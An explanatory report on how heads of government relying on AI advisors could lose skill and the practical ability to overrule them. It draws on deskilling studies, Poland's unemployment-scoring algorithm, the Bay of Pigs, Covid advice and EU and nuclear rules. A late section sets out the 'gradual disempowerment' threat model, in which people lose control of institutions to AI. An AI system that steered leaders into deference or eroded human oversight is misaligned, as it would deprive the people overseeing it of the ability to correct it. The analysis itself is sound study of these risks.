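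The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they flew manually on the way to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent on autopilot. That difference could be due to chance. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight when they had to navigate without the computer. Four of the 16 failed to set the final course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the sequence without a significant error.

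Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that warns pilots of such failures.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed that something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Worked out the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but fewer found its cause, and some found it too late. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. A president who has relied on an AI for years may likewise sense that its advice on a ceasefire is odd without being able to say why. People in a meeting will usually follow a fluent recommendation over an unexplained objection.

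Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 percent of the time when they had to do it themselves. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight while the computer flew it, though a study of 16 people can only suggest this.

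The experiment also can't show that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had tested them years earlier or compared them with similar pilots who flew without automation. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite makes a decline plausible. Researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained well-learned hand skills but were significantly worse at remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

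Strategy is more like navigating a plane than handling its controls. A leader has to know how a negotiation stands, what she has already conceded and what has to happen next. Her closest equivalent to manual skills is probably the ability to chair a meeting or give a speech. If she keeps those skills while her grasp of the policy fades, voters and colleagues will have trouble noticing, because those are the skills they see. She also can't practise the gravest decisions. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for tasks they may never perform for real. A leader prepares for a war mostly by handling smaller disputes, which are the first she would be tempted to leave to an AI.

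### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI to point out adenomas. The doctors then had the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

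The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than the AI may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

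Another study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before they had AI got better at finding them without it, and the others showed no significant change. This study was larger and much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre. In both studies, the doctors still worked without AI part of the time, so neither shows what happens to people who always have it, such as a leader with a chatbot on her phone.

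Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI. If so, their effort fell more than their ability, and they might recover quickly. A prime minister who has only stopped concentrating on her briefings could probably start again within weeks, but one who came to office with an AI and never learned to question a briefing would have no such skill to recover.

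A decline of this size in a leader would go unnoticed. The Polish researchers could detect it because they had 1,443 similar patients and a clear measure of success. Suppose a president's share of right decisions fell by the same six points, from 70 to 64 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 960 of her decisions from before the AI arrived and as many from after, and would have to know which were right.

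### Learning a job with an AI at hand

Experienced people had the skill before they started using AI, but many of the officials who will advise leaders in the 2040s are learning their work with AI now. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how using AI affects learning. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior software engineers used a programming library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

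The engineers with AI learned less, scoring 50 percent on average against 67 percent for the others. They finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The research was done at Anthropic, which also reports how scores varied with the way people used the assistant.

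| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

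These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the better engineers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure long-term effects.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) distinguishes using AI as a substitute, which replaces a person's practice, from using it as a complement, which helps the person practise. The finished work can look the same, so a supervisor who sees only that can't tell who is learning. Yao cites an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Their practice grades rose by 48 percent, but their grades in a later exam without AI fell by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades without harming exam results.

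The closest experiment to policy work involved patent lawyers, who also draft careful text that opponents will attack. David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 firms an AI drafting tool for three months and then took it away. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter about AI and work, reports that on a final task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not. On average, then, they had not lost skill. But the gain went mostly to senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. Juniors showed no average gain, and more of them did either well or badly. The researchers suspect that people need a foundation of expertise before they can learn from an AI.

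Beginners can also benefit from AI. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, describes an experiment by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz. He expected that law students who used AI to pull together legal materials would struggle later without it, but they did better than the others. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effect of years of reliance is unknown.

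A new head of government is an experienced politician but a beginner in most of the subjects she must decide on, so either result could apply to her, depending largely on how she uses the AI. The German minister Wildberger starts from his own loose ideas, which sounds more like practising judgement than replacing it. A minister who asks the chatbot for a finished position paper is closer to the engineers who scored 39 percent.

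Strategy differs from all these tasks because its feedback is slow. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's control group, who worked without AI, saw error messages within seconds and probably learned a good deal from fixing their own errors. A leader gets fewer such lessons from doing the work herself, which weakens the case for alarm. Tetlock found that experts with more years of experience did not forecast better, so a leader may lose less than a programmer would by missing the experience. She would still miss what experience teaches quickly, such as which allies keep their word.

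### Where a ministry keeps its skill

The knowledge of how to run a country's foreign policy is spread among officials at different stages of their careers, the papers they leave behind and their arguments with other departments. AI can weaken each of these even if no individual forgets anything.

Juniors become seniors by doing simple work and having it corrected. A new official drafts a routine reply to an embassy, a senior colleague cuts half of it, and over some years the junior learns why. If an AI drafts the reply, the junior becomes a reviewer from the start. Cline (2026) describes this problem in law firms, where an experienced lawyer can see that an AI memo has missed an important precedent because she once made the same mistake and was corrected. A junior who has never drafted such a memo has no basis for that judgement. Yao describes a similar problem in surgery. When robots let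 the expert surgeon control the whole operation from a console, trainees were needed less, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise, which limited the damage.

Juniors also learn by asking senior colleagues questions. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers, and in 12 of the 13 interviews they had turned to AI for questions about how to write something. They still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, the business's rules and the overall design. This could be an improvement, because seniors can spend their time on matters of judgement, but most of the juniors also said that they learned less deeply with AI. A young diplomat who asks AI how to word a protest may never hear from a senior colleague about past protests that went wrong.

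The ministry may then decide it needs fewer juniors. Suppose it hires 40 graduates a year and loses 5 percent of those remaining from each intake every year. After 20 years, about 14 of each 40 will remain as candidates for ambassador and chief adviser. If it cuts hiring to 10 a year, fewer than four will remain. Nobody at the top will notice for a long time, because the senior officials of 2035 will have joined before the cut. When a prime minister eventually complains that her advisers are weak, the ministry will need another 20 years to train replacements.

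Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the designers of automated plants were relying on skills operators had gained by running the plants by hand, which later operators would not have. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms are now in this position, since most of their gains from AI come from experts who built their judgement before it existed, and says that firms are already hiring fewer juniors. The Signal tracks an estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent behind that of their peers elsewhere. AI may not be the whole cause, and governments hire differently from firms, but a finance minister who wants savings will find junior posts the easiest to cut. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026) warns that if young workers aim for speed and skip the struggle of learning, there will eventually be a shortage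 of leaders.

Archives let officials learn political judgement from people they never met. An official who inherits a border dispute can read what her predecessors proposed, which objections they raised and what they crossed out. If the file holds only an AI's recommendation and a minister's approval, she learns what the government did but not how anyone weighed it. If officials recorded the AI's arguments as their own, as most analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study did, the file may also mislead her about who did the thinking. But a ministry that saved every exchange with its AI would have a fuller record than most governments have ever kept.

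Arguments between departments exercise officials' political judgement. A defence official who wants a new frigate has to learn enough economics to defend the request to the finance ministry, and the finance official has to learn enough about frigates to question it. If both ask similar AI systems to prepare an agreed paper, they may avoid a month of quarrelling, much of it over territory and status, but they also lose their main chance to practise defending a view against someone who wants it to fail. After ten years of agreed papers, the finance ministry might have no one who knows enough about frigates to challenge a request for one, even if it still has the right to object.

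### Governments that relied on consultants

Governments have let outsiders do their thinking before. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that heavy use of management consultants has made governments less capable. Organisations learn by doing, so a ministry that pays a firm to design a benefits system doesn't learn how to design one. It will need the firm next time, and the firm has little reason to end this dependence.

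In September 2020 Lord Agnew, a British minister responsible for government efficiency, made the same complaint. He wrote to senior officials that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service because it deprives able officials of the most challenging work. Bainbridge described a different route to deskilling, in which automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hard cases. An AI advisor could take over both kinds of work, starting with routine papers and moving on to difficult ones as it improves. The government tried to rebuild its own expertise by opening an in-house consultancy in 2021, but closed it in early 2023.

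The best quantitative evidence comes from English hospitals. Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues (2019) compared 120 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, over four years. They found that spending on consultants was associated with lower efficiency on average, although some trusts gained. The same group later found that trusts which used consultants tended to use more of them afterwards, as Mazzucato and Collington would predict.

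This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Struggling hospitals are more likely to call in consultants, and the researchers could only adjust for this statistically because they could not assign consultants at random. Lower efficiency also doesn't necessarily mean lost skill, since a consultant's bad reorganisation could waste money without anyone forgetting how to manage the hospital. A trust might also keep hiring consultants for reasons other than lost skill, such as liking their work or its managers wanting someone to share the blame.

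Reliance on AI would probably spread more easily than reliance on consultants. Consultants are expensive, so a ministry has to justify each contract, and an auditor can add up the bills. An official can ask a hundred questions a day of a chatbot the ministry already pays for, and no invoice shows which decisions it shaped. But the official can also ask the chatbot to explain its reasoning at any hour and for as long as they like, whereas a consulting firm that charges by the day has less reason to teach its client to manage without it.

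### Go players who got better

The strongest evidence that deskilling is not inevitable comes from the board game Go. Professional players improved after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a later program, KataGo, to measure how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 percent, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. Scores changed comparatively little for 66 years. After superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, scores rose by about 0.6 points for familiar moves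 and 1.1 points for moves that made a game unlike any earlier one. These gains add up over a game, because each player makes about thirty of the first sixty moves.

The players seem to have learned something about the game, because memorising the programs' moves, which would be a form of deference, can't explain all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at the 60 percent or so of moves that differed from the program's choice. Moves after the twentieth had also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players even responded better when an opponent made a move that the program would not have made.

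Professional Go players apparently needed more than a superhuman program's moves to improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to compare two periods. From March 2016, the players could study AlphaGo's moves but not its reasons. From October 2017, free programs also showed them the estimated chance of winning after any move they tried, and how the program would reply. The professionals improved meaningfully only in the second period. They had also had more time to learn by then, so the comparison can't prove that the extra information caused the improvement.

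Go players who improved with AI also began to play more alike. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that the largest gains came early in the game, where uncertainty is highest, and that players' moves came to match the program's more often. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI advanced players' knowledge while reducing the diversity of their play. Players can abandon old habits and still all adopt the same new ones. Similar convergence among a president's advisers would remove the disagreement she needs.

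Go players kept thinking for themselves because the rules made them. They could study with a program at home, but a professional who consults one during a match is cheating. Chess has the same rule, and Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, though mostly among weaker players. Yao's own study of 10,419 users of a programming website is consistent with this. Some users' practice followed a pattern that suggested help from AI. This pattern was associated with slower improvement among users who never reached the major contests that ban AI, but among recent entrants who reached one, a shift towards the pattern was associated with better results there. However, Yao inferred the use of AI from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt, and people who were improving without AI would show the same signs.

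Leaders still face some tests without the AI. A prime minister answers hostile questions in parliament, and a president may spend two hours alone with a rival head of state and an interpreter. Either occasion can expose a leader who doesn't understand her own policy. But these occasions mostly test whether she can explain and defend a choice, and she can have the AI draft her answers beforehand. Her staff face even fewer such tests. No rule stops an adviser from using an AI when comparing options, and he may look more competent if he does.

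Governments can't closely copy the feedback that Go players get. A game of Go ends within hours or days with a winner, and a player can then ask the program what would have happened if he had moved elsewhere. A president who accepts a ceasefire can't check an AI's estimate of how the war would have gone without it. Shin and colleagues could use KataGo to evaluate players' moves because it clearly plays better than any human. A researcher who scored presidents by how closely their decisions matched an AI advisor's recommendations would count every act of deference as an improvement.

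Some parts of government are more like Go than others. The members of a central bank's rate-setting committee typically meet about eight times a year, cast individual votes, and see new inflation figures every month. They could write down their own view before reading an AI's analysis, then find out within a year or two which was more accurate. But a leader may have to decide whether to go to war only once in a career.

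## Why the advisor becomes hard to overrule

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. It calculated a score from 24 questions, and a person's group determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people landed in the bottom group, which shut them out of most programmes. The clerk who held the interview could change the assigned group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that clerks did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, although about half of them had done it at least once.

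Overriding the program took effort and carried some risk. The clerk had to type a justification, and a warning said that the system recorded every change. Clerks also had little time, since in 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry kept the scoring formula secret, so a clerk who doubted a result had little basis for challenging it. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the middle group, which made the result partly a budget decision.

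The figure of 0.58 percent probably understates how often clerks resisted. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves, choosing from fixed lists, and could steer the score that way. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work left out homelessness, and one way clerks dealt with this was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the bottom group whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes clerks who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and who worked around it instead of openly correcting it. A president's adviser could similarly reword a question until the AI recommends what he wants, and the file would show no override.

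People outside the job centres ended the scheme. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The human rights commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided which personal data the program used. The government then agreed to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

A head of government has no supervisor and no form to fill in, so some of the clerks' reasons don't apply to her. But even if she keeps her full legal power to overrule an AI advisor, four obstacles can remain:

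- She has no rival analysis to rely on.
- She has no record showing when overrides succeed.
- Her colleagues have already planned around the recommendation.
- Her country's rivals would gain if her government became slower.

### No rival analysis

A president who thinks a plan is wrong needs an alternative. Suppose her AI advisor recommends a naval blockade and supplies the costs, the legal text and a forecast of how each ally will react. If she can offer only a doubt, her colleagues will probably prefer the blockade. In the past, a ministry that disliked the plan might have proposed its own, but it can't do that once it has lost the skill to write one.

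She could ask the same AI to argue against the blockade and have a second plan within minutes, which is better than having no alternative. But both plans would rest on the same reading of the intelligence, and if she asked the AI which was better, she would again be relying on its judgement.

Leaders have had this problem with human advisers too. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to start a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had been president for less than three months and had inherited the plan. The CIA officers who designed the operation also told him it would work, and for secrecy they kept it from the agency's own analysts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said he had meant odds of about three to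 one against.

Kennedy had doubts, but he trimmed the plan instead of rejecting it. To hide America's part in the invasion, he asked for a quieter landing site and cut back the air strikes. The exiles could have escaped into mountains near the original site if the landing failed, but from the Bay of Pigs those mountains were some 80 miles away, across swamps. A leader who distrusts an AI's plan but has no alternative may do the same, changing the details she understands without seeing which other parts depend on them.

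An AI might have served Kennedy better than the CIA did. It would probably have given him a percentage instead of a "fair chance", and it could have checked the escape route against a map in seconds. But if he had asked the same AI to design the invasion and judge its chances, he would have repeated the CIA's mistake of letting planners assess their own plan.

### Knowing what to ask

A leader who knows a subject well can sometimes find the flaw in a plan without a competing analysis. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2017) argues that a leader's foreign policy experience affects how well they monitor their advisers. She compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because many of the same advisers served both George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush. The father had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president, while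 the son had almost no foreign policy experience.

In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on a possible attack. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and General Colin Powell first questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon, because Cheney thought the president had to understand the risks. Bush then asked many questions and concluded that the forces were not ready. In March 2003, when Cheney was vice president and Powell secretary of state, the younger Bush asked his commander, General Tommy Franks, about plans for after the invasion. Franks said that "lord mayors" would be in charge of the main cities and towns, and there was little follow-up.

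Saunders concludes that experienced advisers can't make up for an inexperienced president. Two wars are weak evidence for this, especially since they differed in other ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, and some officials in 2003 may have avoided asking about the aftermath because the answers would have weakened the case for war. Experience also has drawbacks, since the elder Bush's knowledge may have intimidated people who disagreed with him. The younger Bush learned to challenge his advisers much more with time, and by 2007 he had overruled powerful opponents of sending extra troops to Iraq.

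Part of this finding may not carry over to AI. Saunders thinks advisers do better work when they expect a well-informed president to check it. A chatbot's advice won't be more thorough because the president is experienced, although the officials who present it might prepare more carefully. The president's own ability to notice that nobody has planned for the occupation would matter as much as before. AI could also help inexperienced presidents by answering basic questions they might be embarrassed to ask a general.

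### Two cases to learn from

Even a well-informed leader needs to know which of her objections are worth acting on, and she can most naturally learn this from how earlier overrides turned out. The more rarely a government overrides its AI, the less it can learn this way. If it makes 400 decisions a year and overrides the AI on one in 200, it has two cases a year to learn from. Even if each override had only a 50% chance of being right, both would turn out right a quarter of the time.

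Suppose overrides of the advisor are in fact right 70 percent of the time. It would take about 47 overrides to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that they do better than coin tosses.

| Share of decisions overridden | Overrides in a year of 400 decisions | Years to collect 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 50 | 8 | 5.9 |
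| 1 in 200 | 2 | 23.5 |

No government lasts 23 years with the same leader, the same staff and the same AI model. The table also depends on somebody being able to tell whether each override was right, which is often impossible in foreign policy.

Poland was much better placed to learn from its overrides. More than two million people were registered as unemployed when the ministry began planning the scheme. If clerks had changed 0.58 percent of that many results, there would have been over 11,000 cases to study. A job centre can also find out within months whether somebody has found work.

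A leader could learn just as much from the times she disagreed with the AI and followed it anyway, but only if someone wrote down her view. Without that record, her staff will mostly remember the overrides that went badly. They will then probably override the AI less often, which leaves them even fewer cases to learn from.

Leaders sometimes learn a lot from a single case. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy became much more suspicious of confident advice from the CIA and the military, which helped him during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the invasion failed publicly and within days. A leader would learn much less from a slower failure. She can also learn from one disaster to trust her AI less without learning on which subjects.

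### Colleagues who have planned around the advice

A recommendation can become hard to reject before the leader has considered it. Suppose that on Monday an AI recommends sanctions against a neighbouring country, and the president's staff expect her to agree. By Friday the finance ministry has drafted the order, the navy has moved two ships and the foreign minister has told three allies. The president would prefer talks. Suppose she rates talks 5 points better than sanctions on some scale of her own, and rates the harm from changing course at 1 point on Monday and 7 on Friday. She should then overrule the AI on Monday but accept its advice on Friday, even though the case for sanctions is no stronger.

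Human advisors can also become hard to overrule. Before the Bay of Pigs, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, warned Kennedy of a "disposal problem". If Kennedy cancelled the invasion, the exiles would leave their training camps in Guatemala and tell everyone that the United States had lost its nerve. The CIA had created this problem by training the exiles, and the problem became an argument for going ahead.

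AI could make a recommendation harder or easier to overrule. Officials with AI tools can turn a recommendation into draft orders within hours, so more of the work may be finished before the president sees it. If every ministry bases its plans on the same forecasts, the plans will fit together well, and rejecting one will disrupt the others. But officials can also redraft an order within an hour if the president changes her mind. It is harder to recall ships or withdraw promises to allies, so she keeps more freedom if her staff do only the paperwork before she decides.

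### Rivals who gain from a slower government

Overruling an AI advisor once may take an afternoon, but a government has to study every recommendation to find the few worth rejecting. If it spends two days reviewing each one and rejects one in 200, it delays 199 recommendations that it then accepts for every one it rejects.

That delay may be worthwhile if the rejected recommendation would have started a war. But if a rival state answers every trade offer within an hour, a trade minister will argue that the reviews are losing the country business. The opposition can make a similar complaint at home if the government spends a week examining advice that turns out to be right. Nobody can point to a war that a review prevented, so the reviews are harder to defend. This pressure, like the pressure in a crisis, is weak where speed brings little advantage.

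### Losing influence without a hostile AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them directly, for example by voting, and because governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of these people's work, governments need people less and have less reason to look after them. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

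Competition pushes states to hand more power to AI, because a state that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. The same pressure exists in the economy and in culture, and losing human influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep in the others. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even their basic needs.

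Only some of these steps concern advice to leaders.

| Step in the argument | How it applies to an AI advisor | Support |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt AI because their rivals do | Directly | Plausible, since governments are adopting AI, but nobody has shown that rivalry drives leaders to consult it |
| Governments need fewer people | Partly, if an office stops training officials who could object | Mixed evidence on lost skill, mostly from other professions |
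| People keep their votes but lose their influence | Directly, if leaders can no longer reject the advice | Conjecture |
| States stop depending on taxpayers and soldiers | Hardly, since this concerns labour | Conjecture, with oil states as a partial precedent |
| The loss becomes permanent | Only if no country could rebuild its own judgement | Conjecture |

A country could therefore automate most of its economy under a cabinet that debates every AI recommendation, or keep a human workforce under a president who signs whatever the AI proposes.

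In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. People who delegate may still have effective rights to decide, other systems to turn to and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence.

The hardest claim to support is that the loss of human expertise becomes permanent. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model how this could happen. In the model, institutions that keep reacting to visible crises lose the experts who could challenge an AI's decisions, and below some threshold, rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. In the simulation, human capacity reaches that threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual remedies,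 such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, and no government has supplied data to test them.

Poland offers a little evidence that reliance on such a system need not be permanent. Clerks there had almost stopped overriding the program, yet it was abolished about five years after it was introduced. Auditors, campaigners, a commissioner and judges could attack it because none of them needed it for their own work. If they had all relied on the same system to tell them what the law required, they might have found less to object to. The program was also unusually easy to abolish, because 44 percent of job centres said in an official evaluation that it was useless in their daily work, and no foreign government stood to gain from its removal. A president's AI advisor would probably be useful, which would make it much harder to give up.

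### Leaders who ignore experts

One objection is that leaders often overrule experts. In September 2020 SAGE, the committee of scientists advising the British government on Covid-19, called for an immediate "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the spread of the virus. Prime Minister Boris Johnson refused. According to The Week's *Revealed*, SAGE had warned of a "very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences" in its minutes, which it published about three weeks later. On 5 November England began a four-week lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concluded that a circuit breaker in September could have made that lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

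Johnson had some reason to doubt the scientists. In March 2020 they did not know how widely the virus had spread, so they did not advise the government to abandon containment, according to the inquiry findings Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. BBC News notes that specialists in infectious disease dominated SAGE, and that the government had no formal way to weigh the harm lockdowns would do to education or mental health.

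The case is good evidence that leaders are willing to overrule a government's official experts, even when the advice is urgent and nearly unanimous. But Johnson faced only one of the four obstacles, the lack of a record of when overruling SAGE had worked. He had rival analysis, because he had heard from scientists who opposed a lockdown the day before SAGE made its recommendation, and the Treasury was worried about the economy. Ministries had not yet built their plans around a circuit breaker, and no foreign rival stood to gain while he hesitated. The case is therefore weak evidence about what leaders would do if they faced the other three obstacles too.

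AI advice would be harder to reject than SAGE's. Johnson could say that the scientists had considered only the virus. An AI could estimate the effects on hospitals, schools and jobs in the same paper, so he could no longer make that objection, even if the estimates for schools were poor. An AI could also answer each of his objections within seconds, while a committee might need days.

In other ways, AI advice would be easier to ignore. SAGE's members could speak to journalists or resign, and its published minutes let the public see what advice Johnson had rejected. A chatbot does none of this, so a prime minister who consults one in private can reject its advice without anyone knowing. He may find it easier to overrule than his officials do, because they have to explain to him why they rejected its advice.

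### Are stubborn leaders a protection?

A leader who enjoys defying experts is unlikely to defer wholesale to an AI. But he protects his country from the AI's mistakes only if he overrules it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a stubborn prime minister overrules 30 of its answers at random. On average, he corrects three mistakes and reverses 27 right answers.

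A leader can also defy advice without having a plan. According to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions during September and October 2020. SAGE had warned that some of the measures he did introduce were unlikely to work. England still ended up in lockdown, although he had not deferred to anyone.

Stubborn leaders may also be dangerous if they use AI to carry out their own plans. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if a government can control them, don't build power bases of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which appeals to rulers who want control. Frederick the Great's officials could ignore his decrees, but a leader who ignores an AI's strategic advice and still has AI carry out his decisions needs fewer people who could refuse. A government that chose such leaders to reduce deference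 could end up with less restraint on them.

Leaders are also likely to resist the advisor on some subjects and not others. A prime minister may argue with his AI advisor about lockdowns because he has strong views on freedom and expects voters to notice, but have no views on bank regulation or fishing quotas. He could spend years signing whatever it recommends on those subjects.

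## Rules that require a human to decide

The rules that governments have written to keep people in charge of AI usually require a person to make the final decision. Few require that person to form a judgement, and hardly any apply to a head of government. A prime minister who signs whatever an AI recommends on fishing quotas therefore already complies with most of these rules.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

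The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, particularly systems that recommend decisions.

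Most of this falls on the company that builds the system. Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires overseers to form their own view before approving a recommendation. Awareness alone may not help much, since it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiments.

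The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule depends on the checks being separate. If each person would catch four out of five false matches, two people working independently would let through one in 25. If the second person trusted the first one's signature, they would let through one in five, the same as one person alone. EU or national law can waive the rule for the police and border guards, who are among the main users of such systems.

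None of this would apply to a president's AI advisor on war, because *Article 2* exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" leaves some doubt about a chatbot that the same office uses for both naval patrols and fishing quotas, and Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. But the doubt makes little difference, because advising leaders is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, policing and border control. An AI that recommends tariffs to a finance minister would therefore fall outside Article 14 too.

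Article 14 also doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, so they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

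### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have mostly made statements rather than rules about human control of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

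The US Congress came closer to a binding rule in the defence authorisation act for 2025, though the relevant section sets no penalty. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, this protects the human role in carrying out the president's order, after the decision has been made. A president could give the order solely because an AI recommended it without violating the policy. In the same section, Congress welcomed the use of AI in early warning and planning, which shape what a president hears before deciding.

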